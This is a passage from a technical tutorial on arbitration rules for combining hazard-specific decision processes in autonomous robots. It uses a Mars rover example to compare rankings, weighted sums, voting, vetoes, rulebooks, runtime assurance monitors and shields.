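The rover has no such response. If the top-ranked process always has a preference, the resolver always follows it, whatever the other processes report. Ranking the crevice process first makes the rover wait, which is the worst action with respect to the storm, and ranking the storm process first makes it drive fast, which is the worst with respect to the crevice. Comparing the risk figures in strict order gives the same two results, because the second hazard counts only if two actions tie on the first.

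MODIA, a model for self-driving cars by Kyle Wray, Stefan Witwicki and Shlomo Zilberstein (2017), ranks the actions. The car starts a small decision model for each vehicle or pedestrian that it has to deal with, and each model recommends an action such as stopping, edging forward or going. The executor, which is MODIA's conflict resolver, carries out the recommended action that comes first in a fixed order:

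a* = the first action in the order that at least one process recommends

If the order runs from cautious to bold, one recommendation to stop is enough to stop the car. The designer doesn't have to decide whether the cyclist's model outranks the truck's, which would be hard when nobody knows in advance how many models will be running. The resolver again takes one action from each process, plus the order.

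The executor's rule works at a junction because stopping is the cautious response to nearly every other road user. On the rover, an engineer might rank waiting as the most cautious action, followed by slow driving, the detour and fast driving. The crevice process recommends waiting and the other two processes recommend driving fast, so the rover waits because of this ranking, even though waiting has the highest total risk. Before using such a ranking, the engineer should check that the same actions are cautious for every hazard.

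### Adding slack to a ranking

A ranking becomes less rigid if each measure may get slightly worse than its best value. The rule starts with all the actions, A₀, and applies the measures in order of priority:

Aᵢ = { a ∈ Aᵢ₋₁ : Rᵢ(a) ≤ min_{b ∈ Aᵢ₋₁} Rᵢ(b) + δᵢ }

The slack δᵢ is the amount by which measure i may exceed its minimum. With a slack of zero, the rule is a strict ranking. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

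Suppose the crevice comes first and the resolver picks the lowest storm risk among the actions that remain. The choice then depends on the crevice slack:

| Slack on the crevice risk | Actions that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.004 to just under 0.009 | Wait, slow | Slow |
| 0.009 to just under 0.020 | Wait, slow, detour | Detour |
| 0.020 or more | All four | Fast |

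Depending on the slack, the rule can therefore choose any of the four actions. That makes it flexible, but "the crevice comes first" means little until the designer also gives the slack. Switching from slow to detour lowers the storm risk by 0.001 but raises the crevice risk by 0.005, so it isn't an improvement. The rule makes this switch because it ignores differences in crevice risk among actions within the slack.

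The rule requires every risk figure but not a common unit, since it compares crevice risks only with crevice risks and minutes only with minutes. This makes it useful when one measure clearly matters more and people can't agree on an exchange rate between the measures. Choudhury, Saisubramanian, Zhang and Zilberstein (2024) also used it for teams of agents whose tasks are independent but whose side effects depend on what the others do. The agents learn to avoid these side effects while staying within a given slack of the best task performance. In two test domains, this worked better than methods without collaboration.

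A ranking can also leave the task unfinished. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein establish when a problem with several ranked costs has an optimal policy that is proper, meaning it reaches the goal with probability 1. The rover's optimal policy is not proper when crevice risk ranks first with no slack, because the rover waits forever.

### Putting a price on losing the rover

A weighted sum converts everything into one unit. If D(a) is the delay in minutes and L is the number of minutes that a lost rover is worth, the cost of an action is

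J(a) = D(a) + L · Σᵢ Rᵢ(a)

The resolver chooses the action with the lowest score, which is the delay in minutes plus L times the total risk. At L = 1,000, the scores are 22 minutes for driving fast, 24 for driving slowly, 38 for the detour and 60 for waiting. At L = 2,000, they are 44, 38, 56 and 90, respectively. Driving fast and driving slowly have equal scores when 0.022L = 0.014L + 10, which gives L = 1,250. The resolver never chooses the detour or waiting, whatever the value of L, because driving slowly has a lower total risk and a shorter delay than either.

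This rule requires the most from the designer, who has to supply risks on the same probability scale, a delay for every action and a price. The resolver can then accept a small increase in risk to save a lot of time, or a small delay to reduce risk a lot. The rule suits decisions that come up often, where losses and delays add up over many cycles and the average matters most.

Each hazard can have its own weight. In this example both accidents destroy the same rover, so there is no reason to weight them differently, but a fall might deserve more weight than a storm if it also spoiled a site that scientists wanted to study. Even with separate weights, no weighted sum ranks the detour above both ways of driving the direct route. Suppose the rover chose between those two ways at random, driving fast with probability 5/16 and slowly with probability 11/16. On average, the crevice risk would be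 0.009, the storm risk 0.0075 and the delay about 7 minutes. This matches the detour on crevice risk and is better on the other two measures. Whatever the weights, the average weighted sum for the random choice is therefore no higher than the detour's. At least one of the two ways of driving must have a sum no higher than that average, so the detour can at best tie.

Weighted sums tend to miss compromises in this way. A designer who wants balanced risks can try many weights without finding any that select the detour, whereas a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst risk selects it immediately. The detour isn't worth taking here because it raises the total risk, but a weighted sum can also miss a compromise that the designer has good reason to want.

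Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, argues that weighting priorities against each other fails when some of them should be absolute (reported by the journalist Clarence Oxford in *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*, 2026). A robot that gives efficiency too much weight may drive aggressively, and lowering that weight still lets the robot trade safety for efficiency.

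The objection is partly right, because a weighted sum with any finite weight on risk will accept some risk if it saves enough time. But a rover that accepted no risk, however much time it saved, would never leave its landing site, so designers who use a strict ranking have to allow some trade-off between risk and time through slacks and tolerances. The weights in a weighted sum at least make that trade-off easy to see.

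*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) makes a better case against weights. Jones, Wray and Laird simulated an unmanned ship under urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, the ship discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. It can go back about 10 miles before fuel runs short, and the sailor fell somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the weight on rescue against the weight on returning. They found settings that balanced the two well, but in some runs the ship spotted the sailor and then headed for port.

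Jones and colleagues argue, drawing on earlier literature, that most people would regard rescue as a duty once the sailor is in sight, though they didn't study what people would decide in these scenarios. They tried a policy under which the ship turns back if fuel runs low and no one is in sight, but always completes the rescue once a sailor has been spotted. This policy performed nearly as well as the well-tuned weights on both measures. A constant weight cannot represent the change in the rescue's importance once the sailor is in sight, so the designer can let the weight depend on the state or add a rule for that case.

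### Letting the processes vote

Voting sounds fair, and it avoids prices. In a rank vote over four actions, each process gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. The resolver picks the action with the most points:

a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ(a)

| Action | Crevice process | Storm process | Safety total | Task process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
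| Slow | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Detour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two safety processes produce a four-way tie, even though the total risk of waiting is more than twice that of driving slowly. The task process's vote alone then decides the outcome, and the rover drives fast. Ranks don't show that the storm process assigns nearly the same risk to slow driving and the detour (0.010 and 0.009), while the crevice process assigns very different risks to slow and fast driving.

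Rank votes also depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose an engineer adds two even slower ways of driving the direct route, one with risks of 0.005 and 0.011 and a delay of 12 minutes, the other with risks of 0.006 and 0.012 and a delay of 14 minutes. Both are worse than slow driving in every respect, so they shouldn't affect the choice. But with six actions and 5 points for a first choice, slow driving now gets 11 points and fast driving 10, so the rover slows down.

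Graded votes keep more of the information. In Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), from the 1990s, each behavior votes for or against the candidate actions on a scale from −1 to +1. An arbiter multiplies the votes by a weight for each behavior and adds them up:

a* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(a)

Suppose each of the rover's processes gives +1 to its best action, −1 to its worst and proportional values in between to the others. The crevice process then gives slow driving 0.6 and the detour 0.1, and the storm process gives them 0.43 and 0.5. With equal weights, the safety totals are 1.03 for slow driving, 0.6 for the detour and 0 for both fast driving and waiting. Slow driving still wins after the task process's values are added, with 1.36 against 1 for fast driving.

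Stretching each process's risk figures to the range from −1 to +1 can give tiny differences in risk too much influence. If the nearest storm were a thousand kilometres away, the storm process might report risks between one and two in a million, yet its votes would count as much as votes about a crevice right in front of the wheels. The engineer can prevent this with a fixed scale, on which a difference of 0.01 in the risk of losing the rover always changes the vote by the same amount. But then the votes are just risk figures multiplied by a constant, and the rule is a weighted sum again.

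Voting is more useful for steering than for handling rare disasters. A process whose best heading is 20 degrees can also vote for 15 and 25, so the conflict resolver can find a heading that suits several processes. If the votes describe comfort, smoothness or the quality of a camera view, a poor choice does little harm, and the resolver doesn't need exact probabilities.

### Giving each process a veto

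Under a veto rule, each safety process sets a limit θᵢ on the risk it will accept, and the resolver considers only the actions that every process permits:

A_ok = { a : Rᵢ(a) ≤ θᵢ for every i }

The conflict resolver picks the permitted action with the shortest delay. A shield, which blocks actions whose computed risk exceeds a limit, works this way. The resolver doesn't need any risk figures, only a list of permitted actions from each process and the delays from the task process. Different teams can therefore build the safety processes separately and need to agree only on the list of actions.

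With limits of 0.01, the crevice process vetoes driving fast and the storm process vetoes waiting. That leaves slow driving and the detour, and the resolver chooses slow driving because it causes less delay. If a new observation then raised the storm risk of slow driving from 0.010, exactly the limit, to 0.011, the storm process would veto slow driving and the rover would take the detour. The detour's total risk would be 0.018, compared with 0.015 for slow driving, so avoiding a small violation of one limit would make the rover less safe overall.

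When each safety process has its own risk limit, the total risk allowed grows with the number of processes. Two processes with limits of 0.01 each allow an action with a total risk of up to 0.02, and ten allow one with up to 0.10. The engineer can instead divide an acceptable total among the processes, but then each new process lowers the others' limits, so vetoes become more frequent.

Vetoes work well when a hazard has a clear boundary and there are plenty of alternatives. If the rover can take any of fifty paths across a plain, ruling out a dozen still leaves it many choices. In front of the dark line it has four actions, and limits of 0.005 rule out all of them, because the crevice process permits only slow driving and waiting, while the storm process permits only fast driving.

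### Rulebooks

Oxford's news report describes a framework for such cases. Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published it in February 2026 in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* as "Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks". A rulebook contains one rule for each goal, such as avoiding harm, obeying the law or keeping passengers comfortable. For any two rules, the designers can rank one above the other, treat them as equivalent or declare that they can't be compared directly.

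Oxford gives the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car. Braking may not prevent the car from hitting the pedestrian, and swerving may cause a collision with oncoming traffic. Suppose the planner has only hard constraints, which it must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it satisfies if possible. If every action breaks a hard constraint, the planner can only report that the problem has no solution. A rulebook lets the car compare the violations and choose the least harmful action.

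A simple way to compare two actions under partly ranked rules is the following. Let vᵣ(a) be the degree to which action a violates rule r. Then a is at least as good as b if

for every rule r with vᵣ(a) > vᵣ(b), there is a higher-ranked rule q with vᵩ(a) < vᵩ(b)

For the resolver to prefer action a to action b, every rule that a violates more than b does must be outranked by a rule that a violates less. The resolver needs to know how much each action violates each rule, and how the rules rank in importance, though this ranking may be incomplete.

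Suppose the rover's engineer ranks both hazards above delay but declares that crevice risk and storm risk can't be compared. Each action then does worse than every other on at least one of the two, and no higher rule makes up for it, so the rulebook rules out none of the four actions. If the engineer puts the crevice first, the rover waits. If the engineer treats the hazards as equivalent and combines them into one rule against losing the rover, measured by total risk, the rover drives slowly. Somebody still has to decide how the hazards relate, and the format requires the engineer to write that down.

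The main advantage of a rulebook is organizational. As Slutsky explains in Oxford's report, regulators can set the top rules, and manufacturers can add lower-priority rules of their own. A car maker could add a rule about lane discipline without changing the rule against harming people. After a crash, investigators could check whether the car had followed its stated priorities. A weighted sum is harder to audit because it combines all the goals into one score.

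Oxford reports that in tests the algorithms outperformed standard planners in scenarios where those planners failed. A ranking should help most in such scenarios, so the result is little evidence of how the algorithms perform in ordinary driving. Jones and colleagues rated earlier systems against seven kinds of knowledge that they consider necessary for handling unforeseen conflicts. They found that a 2019 version of rulebooks partly met one of the seven, the ability to express preferences as finely as people do, and met none of the others. That is a demanding test for a method designed to write priorities down, but it shows that a rulebook depends on other components to recognize a new kind of conflict or suggest a new action.

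### Who sets the weights and priorities

The engineer who builds the resolver can calculate that fast and slow driving are equally good when losing the rover is treated as equivalent to 1,250 minutes of delay. The mission's owners should decide whether losing the rover is worse than that. If the engineer adjusts the penalty for losing the rover until the simulated rover behaves sensibly, the engineer is making that decision for the owners, who may never find out.

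The mission plan can supply a reasonable starting figure for the loss of the rover. If the rover has 90 days left and drives for 300 minutes a day, losing it means losing 27,000 minutes of driving, and slow driving is clearly better. When only four days remain, the loss is 1,200 minutes and fast driving is slightly better. Taking more risks near the end of a mission makes sense, but a fixed figure or ranking written at launch won't allow for it. The calculation also treats all driving minutes as equally valuable, and the scientists may disagree if the most interesting rock is the last one on the route.

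Limits and priorities usually come from several people. One team may set a limit for crevices and another a limit for storms, each reasonable by itself, but together they may forbid every action. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) studied this problem for software agents whose human supervisor controls them through policies that limit their behavior. They described the kinds of conflict that can arise between these policies and defined methods for resolving them so that the agents keep working.

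Keeping the priorities separate from the task lets the people responsible for them make changes without rewriting the planner. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein of UMass took this approach in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which describes systems that optimize a task while following an ethical framework that the developer chooses. They offer several frameworks based on different moral theories, and tested the approach in driving simulations and in a user study with planning and robotics experts. For a conflict resolver, the equivalent of the framework is a short file of weights, limits and rankings that mission managers can read and sign.

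Someone also has to decide who may change this information during operation. In another simulation, Jones and colleagues had the unmanned ship protect merchant vessels from pirates. Command sends a memo saying that more of the vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. If the ship ignores the memo, it may protect vessels that don't need help while others lose their ransom. The ship has good reason to act on the memo because it came from command, and a random social media post with the same content shouldn't have the same effect. Likewise, a storm forecast from mission control should change the inputs to the rover's resolver, but only after the rover has verified that mission control sent it.

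### When no action is acceptable

With limits of 0.005, every action in the table exceeds at least one limit. The right response depends on the cause of the conflict. Jones and colleagues distinguish three broad causes, each of which can arise on the rover.

Unsatisfiability means that the constraints themselves conflict. One form is direct contradiction, as when one rule forbids driving in thick dust and another forbids stopping in the open in thick dust. Another is incommensurability, where two constraints rest on values with no common unit, such as the rover's survival and the protection of a site that might contain traces of life. Engineers can often find these conflicts by checking the rules against each other before launch. Jones and colleagues note that such conflicts are easier to handle in advance than those that depend on the situation.

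Mutual exclusivity means that the constraints are coherent but no available action satisfies all of them. The usual cause is a shortage of something, such as time or space. The rover in the table doesn't have time to cross slowly and still reach shelter before the storm. It could also be short of space, if the only sheltered ground lay within the safety margin of the crevice. In another form, causal preclusion, satisfying one constraint makes another impossible to satisfy. For example, folding the instruments away protects them from the storm, but the crevice process then loses the use of the cameras it relies on.

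The third cause is uncertainty, which is epistemic if the rover lacks knowledge about the world and probabilistic if the world itself is random. Uncertainty about the dark line is epistemic, because the line either is or isn't a crevice, and a better view would show which. Uncertainty about a sudden gust of wind is probabilistic, and the rover can't predict the gust by looking at the ground for longer.

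Distinguishing between the two kinds of uncertainty helps the resolver decide whether to gather information. Suppose one more camera image, taken in a few seconds, could show what the dark line is. In the nine cases out of ten where the line is harmless, fast driving would have a crevice risk of 0 and a storm risk of 0.002, both below their limits of 0.005. In the tenth case, the conflict would remain and the rover would have lost only a few seconds.

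If time is short, another action may remove the conflict. In one scenario from Jones and colleagues, the unmanned ship sees an unidentified object adrift just as pirates attack a merchant vessel. It can't inspect the object and still reach the pirates in time, and if it leaves, it may not find the object again. The ship sends its aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon and goes after the pirates. The drone usually tracks lifeboats, so the solution depends on recognizing that it can also mark an object. Jones and colleagues present this case as an illustration and don't report simulation results for it.

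The rover might have a similar way out. Suppose a boulder stands a few metres ahead, on the near side of the dark line, and driving into its shelter carries a crevice risk of 0.001 and a storm risk of 0.004. Both limits allow this action, but the resolver can't choose it unless it is on the list and both processes can rate it. The engineer should give the resolver a second, longer list of actions to try after it has exhausted the first.

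Changing the ranking doesn't help when the same duty applies to every option. In another of the pirate scenarios, four merchant vessels come under attack at once, and the ship has the same duty towards all four but can protect only one. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies over 1,000 simulated runs. The best combined a vessel's ransom value with the probability of arriving in time. The other two were to go to the nearest attack and to go to the vessel with the highest ransom value. A rover with a dark line on either side has the same problem, because "crevices first" applies equally to both lines. It has to compare how likely each line is to be a crevice and how likely the rover is to fall in.

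If no new information or action turns up, the resolver needs a last resort. One option is to raise all the limits together until some action passes. Here the detour passes first, when the limits reach 0.009. If the limits are equal, this method always chooses the action whose worst risk is smallest, so it has the same weakness as that rule. It picks the detour, with a total risk of 0.018, when an action with a total of 0.014 is available. When every action breaks a limit and the accidents are equally severe, choosing the smallest total risk is better, and the rover should drive slowly. If the severities differ, the resolver can compare total risks at each level of severity, starting with the most severe.

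Another option is to do nothing. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a rover planner that withholds hazardous actions. If the planner finds a plan whenever one exists and no action fails, every run ends either with the goal verified or in what the paper calls a certified hold. In the full-stack runs, the system withheld the proposed action at all 23 of its decision points and executed nothing hazardous. A comparison rule called FF-Replan acted at all 21 of its decision points, and 8 of those actions were hazardous: six handovers onto an occupied stand and two removals at an energized equipment bay. The safety result assumes that the rover's observations are sound.

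A hold is a good last resort for a handover, because the item stays where it is and nothing gets worse. For the rover facing the storm, holding means waiting, which has the highest total risk in the table, 0.030. Asking for help has the same drawback, because a signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the rover has to do something in the meantime. The engineer should therefore work out whether standing still is safe for each combination of hazards, and store a different last resort for those where it isn't.

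## Working out what the combined system can guarantee

An engineer who has built the safety processes and chosen an arbitration rule can make three different claims about the finished system:

- Every recommendation is optimal in the model of the process that made it.
- The conflict resolver's choice is optimal given the figures it receives.
- The executed policy is safe, meaning that the probability of losing the rover during the mission stays below a stated limit.

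The mission's owners care about whether the executed policy is safe. This is also the hardest claim to prove, because it concerns the whole system over the whole mission. A rover can still be certain to fail even when the recommendations are good and the conflict resolver chooses well between them.

### A shelter on one side and a charger on the other

Suppose the rover stands at position 0 on a line, with a shelter at −2 and a charger at +2. It has three steps to reach the shelter before a storm arrives, and the same three steps to reach the charger before its battery runs out. In each step it can move one position or stay where it is. It can reach either place in two steps, but visiting both takes six.

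The rover can also retreat to a nearby hollow and switch off nearly everything. It then has a 0.05 chance of losing to the storm and a 0.05 chance of losing to the battery. The retreat takes all three steps, so the rover has to start it immediately or not at all. The storm process and a power process report these risks:

| Action in the first step | Storm risk | Power risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
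| Left, towards the shelter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, towards the charger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retreat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The storm process rates staying at 0 because two steps will remain, just enough to reach the shelter. The power process rates it at 0 because two steps are also enough to reach the charger. The conflict resolver adds the figures and stays. In the next cycle, the retreat is no longer possible and the table looks like this:

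| Action in the second step | Storm risk | Power risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the rover does now, it will be lost to either the storm or a flat battery. Yet each process's figures were correct for a rover controlled by that process alone, and the resolver chose the option with the smallest total.

A different arbitration rule would not have helped. The resolver would still have chosen staying if it had picked the smallest worst risk, ranked either hazard first with the other as tie-breaker, vetoed risks above 0.01 or counted rank votes. A longer horizon would not have helped either, since both processes' horizons already extended to the end.

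### Why the processes miss the danger

Each safety process calculates its risks as if, after the present step, the rover will always take the action that is least risky for that one hazard. The storm risk of 0 depends on two moves to the left and the power risk of 0 on two moves to the right. The resolver adds the figures although the rover can't make both pairs of moves. In general,

Σᵢ minᵦ Rᵢ(s′, b) ≤ minᵦ Σᵢ Rᵢ(s′, b)

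where s′ is the state after the present step and b ranges over the actions available there. On the left, every process has its own next action. On the right, all of them share one action, as they must on a real rover. After the rover has stayed once, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same error in systems that learn to maximise rewards. Several learners each estimate action values for one part of a problem, and a component acting as the conflict resolver picks the action whose estimates have the highest weighted sum. In the paper's simplest example, the system can either stay put or collect one of two rewards, r₁ or r₂, which ends the run. A discount factor γ, below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Each learner's estimate for staying includes its own reward one step later,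 so the total for staying is γ(r₁ + r₂).

If both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.9, staying scores 1.8 and collecting a reward scores 1. The system stays, and because its situation hasn't changed, it keeps staying forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. This can also happen when the rewards are unequal. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, staying scores 1.62 and collecting the larger reward scores 1. Breaking ties at random does not free the system, because the scores aren't tied.

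This happened in a simplified version of the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which a player collects fruit in a maze and avoids two randomly moving ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came too close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit hardly affected the totals.

A small discount factor works poorly for hazards, though. At 0.4, an accident ten steps ahead has about one ten-thousandth of its full weight, so the resolver would not respond to a storm until it was almost overhead. Laroche and colleagues prove that a small enough discount factor rules out attractors when the system can undo every move, but their proof requires that no reward is negative, so it does not cover accidents, which are negative rewards.

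If no action is ever worse for any learner than losing a turn, the problem has no attractors at any discount factor and the system keeps making progress. Job scheduling can meet this condition, but driving the rover does not, since every metre towards the shelter takes it further from the charger.

### Evaluating the policy that the rover will execute

The remedy is to calculate every process's risk under the policy that the resolver will actually produce:

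Rᵢ^π(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · Rᵢ^π(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the resolver will choose in state s′. It replaces the action that would be best for hazard i alone.

In the example, the engineer starts from the later step. With two steps remaining, moving left and moving right both have a total risk of 1. Suppose the resolver breaks this tie by moving left. Staying in the first step then has a storm risk of 0 and a power risk of 1, for a total of 1. Retreating still has a total of 0.10, so the resolver now retreats.

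Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars used this idea in 2003 in a design they named Q-decomposition. Each subagent has its own reward function and reports a value for every action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The overall policy is optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates each value using the action the system actually takes next. Q-learning instead updates each value as if the subagent's own best action came next, which can leave the whole system with a poor policy.

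Laroche and colleagues show why in a few lines. In their version, subagent i updates its value after each step by

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, rᵢ the subagent's reward, and a′ the action with the highest total value in s′. Because a′ is the same for every subagent, the engineer can add up all the updates and get the same formula for the total value. That formula is ordinary Q-learning for the whole problem. If each subagent used its own favourite a′, the sum would contain several different next actions and the total would come out too high.

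The argument works only if every process has access to the full state. To predict whether the resolver will move left, the storm process needs the state of the battery and the charger. Giving every process all the variables brings back the huge joint model that the separate processes were meant to avoid. When the learners have only part of the state, they must estimate the resolver's next action, and Laroche and colleagues have no proof that learning then converges. In their maze, it always did. The player did almost as well as the one with γ at 0.4, although it had trouble collecting the last fruit, and it handled noise in the rewards far better.

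One option for an engineer who can't give every process the full state is to add a single shared variable where a conflict is likely, such as whether the battery has enough charge to reach the shelter and then the charger.

Another option is to leave the processes as they are and calculate the risk of the finished system separately. Once the processes and the resolver are fixed, there are no actions left to optimise, and the calculation can skip every state that the rover never reaches. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe software that can compute the probability that a system stays out of a hazard for at least k steps. If the risk is unacceptable, the engineer has to change the system and run the calculation again, because changing one action can alter the risk of every action that leads up to it.

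The software can also check whether a property holds under every possible policy, and therefore under any arbitration rule. One example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues is the property that a robot enters a hazardous cell at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps, whatever it does. This kind of check is rarely useful for a rover beside a crevice, because one possible policy is to drive into the crevice.

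Assuming random later actions is less extreme but has a similar defect. Suppose the rover has to follow a ledge for ten steps, and a random action would take it over the edge with probability 1/3 at each step. Under random actions, the rover would fall with probability 0.98, so a process using this assumption would keep it off a ledge it could easily cross. Laroche and colleagues make the same criticism using a bridge instead of a ledge.

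### When the risks add up to a valid bound

Adding the risks is safe if they describe the same future. Let Fᵢ be the event that hazard i causes an accident. Then

P(at least one accident) ≤ Σᵢ P(Fᵢ)

because every run with an accident counts at least once on the right, whether or not the hazards are independent.

For the resolver's total to be a bound of this kind, four conditions have to hold:

- Every process calculates its risk under the policy that the rover will execute.
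- All the risks start from the same state and cover the same period.
- No process reports a figure below the true probability.
- Every accident that counts belongs to at least one process.

The shelter-and-charger table violates the condition about the executed policy, which is why the total could be 0 even though failure was certain. The crevice model that averages over clear and dusty weather violates the condition about true probabilities. Its figure is far too low during a storm, and no arbitration rule can correct for that.

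When exact risk figures cannot be obtained, an engineer can use upper bounds to meet the condition about the executed policy. If each process reports the highest risk that any permitted later action could lead to, the sum remains valid. The fewer dangerous actions the system permits, the closer these bounds come to the true risk.

### Keeping a backup within reach

When a hazard has a simple remedy, such as braking or pulling up, engineers can often prove that the system will avoid the accident, provided the remedy is always available. They call this approach runtime assurance.

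*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

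Such a system has a primary controller that pursues the task, a backup policy that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that checks what the primary controller is about to do. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control between the primary controller and the backup policy. Another type of monitor adjusts the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires.

On the rover, the task process, the safety processes and the conflict resolver would together form the primary controller. The monitor would check the resolver's choice just before the rover executes it. The proof of safety would then depend on the monitor, the backup policy and the model of the rover's motion, so an engineer could change the arbitration rule without proving safety again.

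The monitor must be able to identify the states from which the backup policy still works. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, all states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car driving toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall, so it is outside the safe set.

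An engineer can compute a safe set for a given backup policy by starting with the constraint set K₀ and removing states in rounds:

Kₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Kₙ : every state that the backup policy can lead to from s is in Kₙ }

The calculation stops when a round removes nothing. Suppose the rover is driving towards a crevice at up to 3 metres per step, and the backup policy is to brake, which lowers the speed by 1 before each move. The rover is lost if its distance from the edge falls to zero. The rounds give these minimum safe distances in whole metres:

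| Speed | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A third round changes nothing. Suppose the rover is 5 metres from the edge at speed 3 and the resolver chooses to continue at that speed. That would leave it 2 metres from the edge, but the table requires 4, so the monitor brakes instead. The rover slows to speed 2 and ends the step 3 metres from the edge, which is within the safe set.

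A monitor that checked only whether the next position was on solid ground would have let the rover continue. In the following step, the rover would have gone over the edge even if it had braked to a speed of 2. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) points out that many systems use this kind of lookahead, in which the monitor simulates the primary controller for a fixed time and switches away from it only if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. A longer simulation does not fix the flaw, because the last chance to avoid the unsafe state may come even earlier.

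If the monitor instead checks that the next state is in the safe set, we can prove by induction that the rover never leaves the set. The rover starts in it. When the monitor allows the resolver's action, it has already checked that the next state is in the set. When the monitor uses the backup policy, the next state is in the set by construction.

If the safe set is too big to compute in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup policy during operation. Hobbs and colleagues describe checking that the simulation ends in one of a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. From 4 metres at speed 3, braking takes the rover to 2 metres, then to 1 metre, where it stops. The simulation ends in a safe state without crossing the edge, so the rover may enter the state where the simulation began.

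The proof depends on assumptions about the real rover. Suppose the rover is on loose sand and its brakes take one step to have any effect. Starting 4 metres from the edge at speed 3, it moves 3 metres and then 2, and goes over the edge, even though the table lists that starting state as safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model.

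The monitor needs a margin for measurement error. If the sensors put the rover 7 metres from the edge, give or take 1 metre, the monitor has to assume it is only 6 metres away. Continuing at speed 3 might then leave only 3 metres, so the monitor brakes. With an exact reading of 7 metres, it would have let the rover continue. The backup policy also has to work whenever the monitor triggers it, which is hard to ensure when the rover rarely uses its brakes.

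### Shields for one hazard and for several

As Miller and colleagues describe it, a shield permits an action if some policy can keep the system safe starting from the resulting state. This test permits more actions than one based on a single fixed backup policy. If the rover could turn alongside the crevice as well as brake, some states that the braking table excludes might be safe.

The engineer can compute the shield using the same rounds as before, but keep a state if at least one action leads only to states still in the set. Miller and colleagues describe this calculation as solving a game against the environment. It requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation.

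Two shields that work separately can fail when they run together. In the shelter-and-charger example, the storm shield permits staying because the rover can still go left, and the battery shield permits staying because the rover can still go right. In the next step, the storm shield permits only left and the battery shield permits only right, so the rover has no permitted action. A state can belong to both safe sets even though no single policy keeps the rover in both.

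Combining the sets does work if one backup policy handles both hazards. Braking to a halt protects the rover from both a crevice and a boulder, so from any state in both safe sets, braking leads to another state in both. Braking doesn't protect the rover from a storm, so for a crevice and a storm the engineer has to compute one safe set with both hazards in the model. In the shelter-and-charger example, that calculation would have shown at the start that no action could rule out both accidents. The resolver would then have had time to compare the risks and make the rover retreat.

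With many hazards, no action has zero risk. A shield can then permit any action whose risk is below a limit, but it usually calculates that risk as if the rover will take the least risky actions afterwards. If the task process instead takes an action near the limit in every cycle, the rover's total risk can grow far beyond the limit.

### Finding the best time to switch

A monitor that relies on a safe set can also interfere more than it needs to. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the primary controller alternates forever between two harmless states, but the backup policy would cause an accident if it took over in one of them. A monitor that requires a usable backup never lets the primary controller run.

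Miller and colleagues therefore treat switching as a decision problem in its own right. The model has the form of an MDP with two actions, "use the primary controller" and "use the backup". Each step under the primary controller might earn a reward of 1, and each step in an unsafe state costs a penalty of

p = r_max / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

where r_max is the largest reward for a single step, n the number of states and γ the discount factor. Without penalties, the rewards of a whole run can never add up to more than r_max / (1 − γ). If a policy that picks one fixed action per state ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than n steps, so even after discounting, the penalty outweighs everything the policy could earn. A policy that causes an accident therefore has a negative total, while a safe one has a total of at least zero. If the best policy has a negative total, no safe policy exists.

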